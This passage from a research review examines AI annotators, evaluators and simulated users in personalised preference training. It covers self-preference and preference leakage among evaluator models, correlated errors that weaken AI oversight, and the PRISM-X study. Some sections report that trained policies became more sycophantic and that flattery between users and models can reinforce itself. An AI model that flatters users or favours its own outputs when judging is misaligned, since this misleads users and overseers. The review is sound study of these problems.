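About a third of the comparisons with a version written for a random reader had no clear winner. Still, all three evaluators could identify the intended reader, and the tailored version's advantage grew when the two readers had less in common. Some of this personalisation may be a simple matter of length. In Wen and colleagues' six examples, all three readers who like to deliberate get long explanations, while two of the other three get very short ones. No human readers took part, and the evaluators' judgements may rest on the same assumptions as the annotator's about what such people want.

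Stricter filtering made the labels more stable but may have made them less personal. In a small trial with 30 claims and three readers each, Wen and colleagues compared accepting a choice that was the same in three of the four orders with requiring all four. Under the stricter rule, 82 per cent of labels survived another check, compared with 71 per cent under the looser one. But the stricter rule kept only 31 per cent of the choices instead of 77 per cent, and two readers of the same claim then differed 33 per cent of the time instead of 46 per cent. The last comparison is uncertain because few choices remained under the stricter rule, but it suggests that a developer who picks an annotator for its consistency could end up with fewer of the labels that distinguish users.

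The annotator did not have to write well for the policy to benefit. The trained 4B policy's explanations beat Qwen3.8-27B's own rewrites in 89 per cent of decided comparisons, on average across the three evaluators. But GPT-5.6-Sol had written the first training examples, so the policy did not learn from the annotator alone.

### An experiment that would isolate the annotator

A proper test would start with real people who describe what they want from an assistant and choose between responses to a common set of questions. Several annotator models would then label the same pairs on behalf of the same people. Three sizes of model from one family would be a good start, since models from different developers differ in more than capability. Adding a leading model could show whether the trend continues.

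The researchers would pair each of the three annotators with three levels of detail about the user, giving nine sets of labels. The levels are nothing, a short demographic profile, and the person's own description with some of their past choices. Each description has to be worded the same for every annotator, because otherwise a stronger model could gain by writing better personas, as GPT-4 did in *WikiPersonas*. The policy should receive the full description in all nine conditions, so that only the annotator's knowledge changes.

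Instead of filtering out inconsistent labels, which would give each annotator a different training set, the researchers should keep every pair and record how sure the annotator was. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) offers a useful model for this. Its judge makes 16 choices per comparison, four for each combination of two orders and two ways of naming the options. If the judge picks the first option $n$ times out of four, the log-odds for that combination are

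$$\log\frac{n + \tfrac12}{4 - n + \tfrac12}$$

and the average over the four combinations, adjusted for order and naming, becomes a probability. Sixteen matching choices give 0.9 instead of certainty. The results go into a fixed table, so that every method faces exactly the same judge.

Participants' own choices would determine which pairs are shared and which are user-specific. If 20 people judge each pair, a pair could count as shared when at least 18 of them agree, and as user-specific when each response gets at least six votes. Each annotator would then get one score for agreement on the shared pairs and another, $d$, for the user-specific ones. These scores would show, before anyone trains a policy, whether capability improves the labels that matter for personalisation.

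After training, the people described should judge the responses themselves, without knowing which policy wrote them. They should compare the strong annotator's policy directly with the weak annotator's, since win rates against a shared baseline can hide a difference between two good policies. Let $W_0$ be the share of these comparisons that the strong annotator's policy wins when neither annotator knew anything about the user, and $W_1$ the share when both had the full description. The benefit specific to personalisation is then

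$$W_1 - W_0$$

Suppose $W_0$ is 56 per cent and $W_1$ is 63 per cent. The six points above 50 per cent in the first comparison would come from the stronger annotator's better general judgement, and the additional seven in the second from its better use of the description. Detecting a seven-point difference reliably takes about 800 comparisons in each condition, or ten from each of 80 people. A real study would need more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. It would also need several training runs for each policy.

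Participants should also compare a response written for them with one that the same policy wrote for somebody else, as the simulated readers did in the fact-checking study. If the strong annotator's policy beats the weak one's, but participants' preference for their own responses is no larger with the strong policy than with the weak one, the extra capability has probably improved the writing for everyone without making it more personal.

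## Could a stronger annotator raise scores without serving users better?

A policy's win rate can rise after a switch to a stronger annotator even if its users gain nothing. The new labels may only be making up for weak example responses earlier in training, in which case better examples would have had the same effect. Or the evaluator's preferences may match the annotator's, so that the policy scores well by learning to produce what those two models rate highly.

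### Labels that make up for weak examples

In the open recipes that Sharma and colleagues examined in 2024, a *teacher* model wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger model labelled the preference pairs. They rebuilt this pipeline with about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public dataset whose responses came from GPT-3.5, and with base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families:

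1. They fine-tuned the base model on the teacher's responses to 10 per cent of the instructions. For Llama 7B, using all the instructions had been barely better than using a tenth.
2. For the other 90 per cent, they paired a response from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned policy, and GPT-4 or Claude picked the better one.
3. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the labels raised win rates by more than ten points for nearly every base model. Mistral 7B gained 14.4 points to reach 71.1 per cent, while Llama 7B gained much less and reached 45.0 per cent.

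Fine-tuning on GPT-4's own responses, with no labels, matched or beat this pipeline every time. For Mistral 7B, the gain was roughly 20 points. The pattern was the same when Claude wrote the responses, labelled the pairs and did the evaluation. When GPT-4 wrote the examples and also labelled the pairs, its labels added little or nothing beyond fine-tuning. Labels helped a lot only when the annotator was stronger than the model that wrote the examples.

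The base model also limited the effect of the labels. Mistral 7B scored 68.5 per cent when trained on pairs containing Llama 7B's responses, and Llama 7B scored 47.6 per cent when trained on pairs containing Mistral's. Swapping the pairs changed each score by less than three points, while the two base models stayed more than 20 points apart. Two annotators may look equally good because the policy learns little from either one's labels.

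### Why perfect labels may not be enough

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues built a toy *bandit* problem, in which a policy chooses among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. A strong teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of reward, and a weak student's on the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labelled using the true reward, so the annotator was perfect. The first policy still earned more reward on average. The student had rarely tried the best actions, so the labels could not reinforce them.

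As a rough illustration, suppose an excellent response scores 1 higher than anything the policy normally writes, but the policy gives it one chance in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and it still appears only about 2 per cent of the time. Halving $\beta$ would make it appear almost every time, but the odds of a response that the reward model overrates by 0.2 would then rise by a factor of 55 instead of 7.

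The bandit explains only part of what happened with the language models, because each of their pairs included a response from the teacher. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the best available response was usually no better than GPT-3.5 could write, which fits the bandit explanation. With GPT-4 as the teacher, the preferred response in nearly every pair was probably GPT-4's rather than the small policy's. The policy had already learned to imitate GPT-4, so those labels added little new information.

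### How far the finding extends

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that human feedback is also unnecessary. A paid worker may not have the time or knowledge to write a detailed, insightful answer, yet may recognise one at once, so human comparisons can contain information that human-written examples lack. Strong language models have less of this difficulty, and comparing can even cost more than writing because they have to read both responses first. Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to be useful when the pairs contain good enough responses and the labels are accurate.

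Later work has mostly accepted the finding without retesting it. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) takes it to mean that the benefits may come from better data and not from reinforcement learning. No one seems to have published a direct replication with current models.

Imitating a stronger model can't explain every gain from preference training. Lee and colleagues improved a policy with scores from its own initial checkpoint, and Geng and colleagues improved one with preference pairs from two models that were no better than the policy itself.

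The choice of evaluator may also explain some of the fine-tuned baseline's advantage in the original experiments. GPT-4 and Claude each judged the policies that had learned to write like it. Sharma and colleagues chose this setup so that training and testing would reward the same preferences. But a policy that imitates GPT-4 may copy more of its style than one that learns only from its labels, and GPT-4's judgements may favour that style.

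### Do models prefer their own answers?

Many studies have found that language models tend to choose their own responses over others. This isn't necessarily bias, because a strong model's responses may be better. Researchers therefore counted how often a model chose its own response when the alternative was better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this count is also misleading. A model that answered a question badly probably finds the question hard, so it may also struggle to judge other answers to it. If it guesses, it will pick its own bad answer half the time, even without favouring itself.

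Their remedy is to replace the model's own bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model. Let $s(A, R)$ be the probability that the evaluator prefers response $A$ to a better reference response $R$. Self-preference is then

$$\Delta = s(\text{own}, R) - s(\text{other}, R)$$

If an evaluator picks its own worse answer 40 per cent of the time and another model's worse answer 36 per cent of the time, only the difference of four percentage points counts as self-preference.

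Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 favoured other models' worse news summaries over its own.

The remaining bias matters for anyone choosing a stronger annotator. These are the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval:

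| Evaluator | Chose its own worse response | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger models chose their own worse responses less often, so they look fairer on the simple count, but they show more self-preference after the control. The smallest models were close to guessing, while the 32B model judged other models' responses well but was more lenient with its own. Factors other than size also matter, since Gemma 2 9B had a self-preference of 22.9 points. Three other language models decided which responses were worse on this test, so some of the remaining self-preference may be a real difference in taste. Asking the evaluators to reason first did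 not reliably reduce self-preference, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they did so.

### Preference leakage

An evaluator can also favour a policy that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of responses, then had the three large models compare these copies, or *students*, two at a time. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B in place of Mistral 7B.

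For two models A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that A gives its own student against B's, and $\bar w_A$ the average of the win rates that A and B give that student. With $w_{BB}$ and $\bar w_B$ defined in the same way, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - \bar w_A}{\bar w_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - \bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

Suppose each evaluator gives its own student 62 per cent of the wins and the other student 38 per cent. Both averages are 50 per cent, and 62 is 12 points above that, so the score is $12/50 = 24$ per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini scored close to this, at 23.6 per cent for the Mistral students and 27.9 per cent for the Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4 and 21.9 per cent, respectively.

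The objection from Roytburg and colleagues is weaker here because an evaluator that guesses gives each student about half the wins, which pushes the leakage score towards zero.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the evaluator was related to the model that wrote the training responses. They tested this only on Mistral models trained on responses from GPT-4o and Gemini, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

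| Relationship between writer and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the evaluator's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The leakage score also depended heavily on the training method, falling from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent when GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled preference pairs for DPO. In an even match, each evaluator would then give its own student about 52.6 per cent instead of 61.8. Leakage from labels alone is therefore fairly small, though it could still account for all of a two- or three-point gain from a new annotator. The comparison also strengthens the doubt about the baseline trained on GPT-4's own responses, since fine-tuning on responses produced far more leakage than labelling did.

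The evaluators favoured their students even though, when asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students' responses apart 82.4 per cent of the time, so the responses contained consistent traces of their source. Rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

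A leakage score shows that two evaluators disagree, but not which one is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs of responses, with one response in each pair coming from a student of GPT-4. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to favour its student, with an error rate 17.8 points higher in that direction than in the other. Neither warning GPT-4 about the bias nor paraphrasing the responses helped, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

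Labels can pass on more than a preference for certain wording. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes students that moved towards a teacher's values after learning from its answers to tasks containing no opinions about social groups. An annotator's tastes might likewise affect a policy on subjects the labels didn't cover.

### Different models with the same mistakes

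Using an evaluator from another company may not solve the problem, because models from different companies can be alike. GPT-4o and Llama had a leakage score of almost zero for the Mistral students. This could mean that neither favoured its own student, or that their preferences were so similar that each rated both students equally, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they choose the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Their measure corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of ten-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right on 49 per cent and pick the same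 wrong option on about 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. If the two models actually agree on 70 per cent, their similarity is 0.4.

Goel and colleagues had nine evaluators mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The evaluators gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble good evaluators, but 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 per cent.

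Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger evaluators were less affected by similarity, which favours using stronger ones. But among 130 models, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even between models from different developers. As models improve, an evaluator from another company may therefore provide a less independent check.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues reached a compatible result with 18 models from six families and a stricter allowance for difficult questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) counts how often two models failed the same question beyond what its difficulty would predict, giving easy questions more weight. If two models each fail 10 per cent of the questions at some level of difficulty, they should both fail about 1 per cent by chance, so a shared failure rate of 4 per cent would suggest a common weakness.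 Models that shared more of these excess failures accepted each other's wrong answers more readily, with correlations of about 0.5 on one test and 0.45 on another. Giving less weight to evaluators with shared failures made a panel's verdicts 3.5 points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

These tests had right answers, so they measured shared errors rather than shared tastes. Goel and colleagues also note that their correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. There is some evidence of shared taste as well. As described earlier, recent models agree with one another about writing far more than they agree with human readers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) attributes the bias to familiarity, meaning that a model favours text that resembles its own patterns, whoever wrote it. In that study's data, people preferred one teaching assistant's feedback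 to another's, but the language model ranked them the other way round, even though no model had written either.

### Why personalisation is especially exposed

In a personalisation project, the same model may write the persona, label the response pairs for that persona and judge the trained policy. The score then measures how closely the policy matches that model's assumptions about the user. If the annotator's labels favour gardening tips for a 70-year-old, the policy will learn to offer them and the evaluator will score them highly, even if the actual user would rather build a synthesiser.

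Suppose the annotator's picture is right about a share $a$ of a user's personal choices, and the policy follows that picture on a share $f$ of them. An evaluator with the same picture gives the policy a score of $f$. If the policy's departures from the picture are random, the share that suits the real user is

$$fa + (1-f)(1-a)$$

Suppose a new annotator labels more consistently but understands users no better, and $f$ rises from 80 to 90 per cent. The measured score rises by ten points. If $a$ is 0.65, the share of responses that suit the user rises by only three points, from 59 to 62 per cent. For a user whose tastes go against the stereotype, with an $a$ of 0.3, that share falls from 38 to 34 per cent.

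Li and colleagues found that leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on subjective tasks such as writing. Personalisation also depends on subjective choices, with no answer key to expose mistakes. If the annotator and the judge share a bias towards responses that mention the user's interests, that bias would look like good personalisation. FSPO's win rate was higher when GPT-4o judged the responses than when people did, which may reflect such a shared bias, although the two tests differed in other ways.

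### Checks that separate the explanations

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a baseline on the annotator's own responses | Labels that only make up for weak examples | A taste common to annotator and evaluator |
| Add an evaluator from another model family | A taste specific to one family | Assumptions common to many models |
| Assign personas at random | Gains unrelated to the individual user | A consistent but false picture of the user |
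| Have users judge responses to their own requests | A false picture of the user | Small effects, unless many people take part |

For the fine-tuned baseline, the annotator should receive each persona and write the response itself. The baseline then learns from these responses, with the same prompts and personas as the policy trained on the annotator's labels. If the two do equally well, the labels added nothing that the annotator's own responses couldn't provide. The annotator should not judge this comparison, because the baseline learns to imitate it and so picks up more of its style than the other policy does.

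A second evaluator is most informative when the developer also has a second annotator. Suppose annotators A and B each train a policy, and A's policy wins 62 per cent of comparisons when A is the evaluator and 54 per cent when B is. If both evaluators favour their own policy equally, the true win rate of A's policy is estimated by the average, 58 per cent, and each evaluator adds four points to its own policy's score. If B's figure were 38 per cent instead, the average would be 50, and the apparent advantage of A's policy would be entirely due to the choice of evaluator.

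*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) shows how much a separate evaluator can change a result. One language model supplied the training labels and another tested the trained ranking systems. A system trained directly on the labels scored 0.577, while a simpler system that learned from it scored 0.771. The paper attributes this gap to the first system having enough capacity to learn the labelling model's quirks. It also acknowledges that the two language models probably had overlapping training data and so similar assumptions about society.

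The second evaluator should be chosen for its biases as well as its agreement with human labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models as judges and found that three favoured longer responses, while the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. An evaluator that is slightly less accurate but doesn't share the annotator's main bias may be the better choice.

To test whether the annotator's knowledge of users matters, the developer can have it label each user's pairs with another user's persona, chosen at random, then train a second policy on those labels while still giving that policy the correct personas. If the second policy does as well as the one trained on correctly matched labels, the gain came from general quality. A quicker test changes only the persona in the trained policy's prompt. This can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a response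 for the wrong person may be worse than one for nobody in particular. The comparison should therefore also include a response generated without a persona.

Neither version would catch the mistake about the 70-year-old, because labels based on the stereotype do change with the persona, and another model may well reproduce the same stereotype. Human evaluation can catch it if the judges are the users themselves, because outsiders who read the same persona might also choose the gardening tips.

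## Do simulated users and real users reach the same verdict on personalised models?

The best judges of a personalised policy are the people whose preferences it was trained on, but researchers seldom ask them. Singh and colleagues recruited new participants for their human test, and Zhang, Liu and August relied on outside annotators. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained models on the preferences that PRISM participants had given in 2023, and in 2025 they had 530 of those participants, from 52 countries, judge the results. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in a matching experiment.

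### The same people, two years later

PRISM participants first described their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then wrote their own opening messages, rated up to four responses to each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

After two years, the share of returning participants who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. Their wishes had changed much less. When the researchers showed them their old descriptions of how a model should behave, 92 per cent agreed that these still held.

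Participants compared four models:

- The *base model* was Llama 3.1 8B in its standard chat version.
- The *prompted model* had information about the participant in its prompt, either demographic facts alone or these facts plus the participant's own description and a profile written by GPT-4o. Half of the participants got an 8B version and half a 70B version.
- The *pooled policy* was the base model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences together.
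- The *individual policy* learned from the same preferences, but also knew whose they were.

Each participant went through four rounds, one on any topic they liked and the others on their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They sent one opening message to all four models, without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite response. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the models, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

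### How the individual policy represents a person

The individual policy uses P-DPO, the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues. It puts ten *soft tokens* in front of the prompt. These are lists of numbers that the model processes as it would process words, though they correspond to no actual words. Together they form the user's *embedding*,

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k} V_k$$

where the ten components $V_k$ are the same for everyone and the weights $w_{u,k}$ belong to user $u$. Training therefore has to learn only ten numbers for each person, which suits a dataset with so few ratings from each.

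For a preference pair from user $u$, let

$$h(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, except that the policy now also sees the user's embedding. P-DPO calculates it a second time for a generic user $u_0$ and combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(h(u)) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(h(u_0))\big]$$

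Kirk and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose a participant preferred a blunt answer that most people would reject. The policy might learn to favour that answer with the participant's embedding ($h = 1$) and to avoid it with the generic one ($h = -0.5$). The losses are 0.31 and 0.97, which combine to 0.64. The pooled policy has only one $h$ for this pair, so it can't satisfy both the participant and the majority.

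### What the participants preferred

| Model | Favourite opening response | Rating, compared with the base model | The same, adjusted for length | Weekly price, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual policy | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled policy | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted model | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

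The ratings run from 0 to 100, and the prices are hypothetical because nobody could subscribe. Conversation didn't change the order of the models. Compared with the base model, the odds that a participant ranked a model first were 1.7 times as high for the individual policy, 1.6 times for the pooled policy and 0.8 times for the prompted model.

The policy trained on pooled preferences achieved three quarters of the individual policy's lead in the ratings. Linking preferences to individual users added only 1.5 points out of 100, which was just statistically significant. In the rankings, the difference between the two policies could easily be due to chance.

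Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than one might expect. They also point out that the pooled policy can personalise a little through the subject of a request. If people who ask about religion tend to like careful answers, the policy can learn to answer religious questions carefully without information about who is asking. Forty-six ratings may also be too few to learn much about a person. The experiment didn't test the individual policy with somebody else's embedding, which would have shown more directly how much the right embedding mattered.

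Asking participants which model *felt* personalised didn't help separate these explanations. They picked the same opening response as their favourite and as the most personalised in 79 per cent of rounds, so the question about personalisation may largely have measured how much they liked the response.

The poor result for prompting is probably weak evidence about today's leading assistants, because the prompted models were small by current standards and the researchers had not optimised the prompts. Richer information did help. The versions with a GPT-4o profile averaged a rating of 59, compared with 52 for those with demographic facts alone and 65 for the individual policy.

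### Longer, more specific and more flattering

The researchers told all four models to answer in around 50 words, but the two trained policies averaged 355 characters in their first response, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters raised a response's odds of being the favourite by 57 per cent.

Adjusting for length reduced both policies' leads in the ratings by more than 40 per cent and halved the individual policy's lead over the pooled one, to 0.7 points. That lead disappeared in the rankings, where both policies now had 1.19 times the base model's odds of coming first. Kirk and colleagues take the individual policy's remaining advantage over the base model as a sign that personalisation offers more than length. But the pooled policy kept a similar advantage without any information about the individual. The adjustment may also be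 too large, since people may talk for longer with a model they already like.

GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for other traits on scales from 1 to 10. The trained policies scored 0.46 higher than the other two models on specificity, 0.50 higher on *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend instead of a tool). At equal length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that participants mainly rewarded useful detail and, to a lesser extent, flattery. Participants gave their ratings after a few minutes, so the ratings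 don't measure whether the flattery would serve them well over months of use.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

GPT-4o simulated each participant from their demographic details, values and description of how a model should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations from a round and ranked the models. In another, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. The researchers compared its rankings with the participants' rankings in 1,855 rounds.

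To get an overall score for each model, they used the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to rankings. If model $i$ has a score of $v_i$, the probability that it comes first is

$$P(i \text{ first}) = \frac{v_i}{v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4}$$

and the same rule then picks second place from the remaining three.

For individual rankings, they used *Kendall's tau*. Four models form six pairs. If the simulator and the participant order $C$ of these pairs the same way and $D$ the opposite way, then

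$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If the simulator swaps only the participant's top two models, tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

| Measure | GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own | Participant's ratings against their own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of overall scores with the human ones | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
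| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same first choice | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o ordered about 61 per cent of pairs the same way as the participant when it read the participant's conversations, and 55 per cent when it held its own conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs.

The last column is a demanding standard because participants rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes. They might have been less consistent a week later or after a fresh set of conversations. The model they wrote to first after the opening responses, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only 30 to 39 per cent of rounds.

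### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. A simulator that picks A for 60 people and B for 40 at random gets the overall result exactly right. But on average it matches only 36 of the people who prefer A and 16 of those who prefer B, or 52 in all. It could match as few as 20 people and still produce the correct 60–40 split.

The high correlations in *PRISM-X* are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers only four models. Suppose the human scores follow the odds of coming first, which were 1.7, 1.6, 1 and 0.8. A simulator that gave both trained policies the same score and both other models the same lower score would reach a correlation of 0.98, even though it didn't distinguish the individual policy from the pooled one.

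The simulations disagreed about whether the individual policy was better than the pooled one, the comparison that mattered most for personalisation. GPT-4o ranked the individual policy first when it held its own conversations, but the pooled policy first when it read the human ones. The human users had only a slight preference, so neither order is clearly wrong. But a developer who relied on one of these simulations could have decided that individual training was worthwhile or that it wasn't, depending on which one they used.

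The same odds imply that people ranked the individual policy first in about a third of rounds. Always naming that policy would therefore match their first choice as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. If the odds also apply to the lower ranks, always giving the overall human order would reach a tau of about 0.22, as high as GPT-4o's when it read the conversations. A developer wouldn't know the human order in advance, but the comparison shows that little of this agreement requires knowledge of the individual.

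GPT-4o beat a fixed guess on first choices when it was given the conversations (40.1 per cent). It may have done so by identifying which conversation had gone well, with little help from the participant's profile. The researchers didn't run it without the profile, so it's unclear how much the profile helped.

Some of the overall agreement came from biases that people and GPT-4o shared. Length and specificity each raised the odds of coming first by about as much for GPT-4o as for people. Such biases can produce the right ranking of models for reasons that have little to do with any particular user.

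### The first model wins

GPT-4o was instructed not to let the order of the models influence its ranking. But after its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best in 44.9 per cent of rounds and the model in last position best in 7.2 per cent. When it read the participants' conversations instead, the figures were 33.8 and 15.0 per cent. People's rankings were much closer to the 25 per cent expected for each position if order had no effect, with a slight preference for the last one (28.6 per cent).

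This helps to explain why GPT-4o did much better on average than for individuals. The researchers shuffled the order in every round, so the bias helped each model about equally often and largely cancelled out in the overall scores, but it could still distort any single ranking. Averaging over several orders, as Lee and colleagues did with pairs, would probably improve the individual results.

### Safer topics and more agreeable users

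The simulated users also discussed different topics from real users. They often chose familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real users brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration, or events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users also resembled one another much more than real users did. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real users varied most.

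GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages as well, again from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message barely changed its accuracy. Its first choice still matched the participant's in about 32 per cent of rounds, so different topics can't be the only reason for the mismatches.

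The models also gave simulated users more specific, more opinionated and, overall, more sycophantic answers than they gave real users. Sycophancy developed differently too within conversations that involved either of the two trained policies and had at least three user messages. When a real user's message scored one point higher on sycophancy, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic reply was followed by a slightly higher score for the user's next message. The second effect was the same with simulated users, but a more sycophantic simulated user got a slightly less sycophantic reply (by 0.08 points).

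A developer who used these simulated users to test for flattery could therefore miss a cycle in which the user and the model reinforce each other. The difference between people and simulated users was clear, although the effects are small for each message and the correlations don't prove that one message caused the next.

### Does a stronger model simulate people better?

All these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the researchers prompted but did not train. The results do not show what a stronger simulator would do. Other recent work compares simulators, but mostly on different tasks.

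*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* used 29 real tests in which people had chosen between designs for websites, apps and other products. The tests covered 78 choices and 2,073 people. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as the human group on 53 per cent of the choices, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so on 65 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes from that that the choice of model made no difference. But with only 78 choices, the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to an improvement of more than 25 percentage points. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs a platform that companies use to test designs on people.

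Imitating people one at a time, as personalisation research normally does, worked much worse than imitating a group. When GPT-4.1 received a summary of the whole audience and produced 20 answers at once, its distribution of choices differed significantly from the human one on 44 per cent of the tasks. When it played each participant separately, the distributions differed significantly on 91 per cent, because the simulated participants kept choosing the same design.

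Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both the simulators and the people played customers of an airline or a shop and dealt with the same AI agent. An index from 0 to 100 measured how closely each simulator matched people in behaviour, in the agent's success rate and in ratings of the service. One group of people scored 92.7 against another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the older GPT-4o scored 71.2, slightly below the smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. More capable models tended to be better simulators among OpenAI's models, but not reliably among other developers' models.

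These simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human it seemed by 55 per cent of the scale and its overall quality by 18 per cent. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct a simulator's behaviour by adding what they had learned about people to its prompt. Some traits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and used only GPT-5 mini, so a better prompt may still exist.

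### Training a model to be the user

Chat models are trained to be helpful, clear and patient, which prepares them poorly to simulate users. Researchers increasingly train simulators on real conversations instead, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026).

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train models to write the person's side. They measured the models' *perplexity*, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 7 is like choosing evenly between seven options. On messages from PRISM, which the models had not seen in training, the 8B version scored 7.4 and the 1B version 10.3. Ordinary Llama chat models of about the same sizes scored 36.3 and 20.8 respectively. The larger model predicted users better than the smaller one after this training,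 but worse without it.

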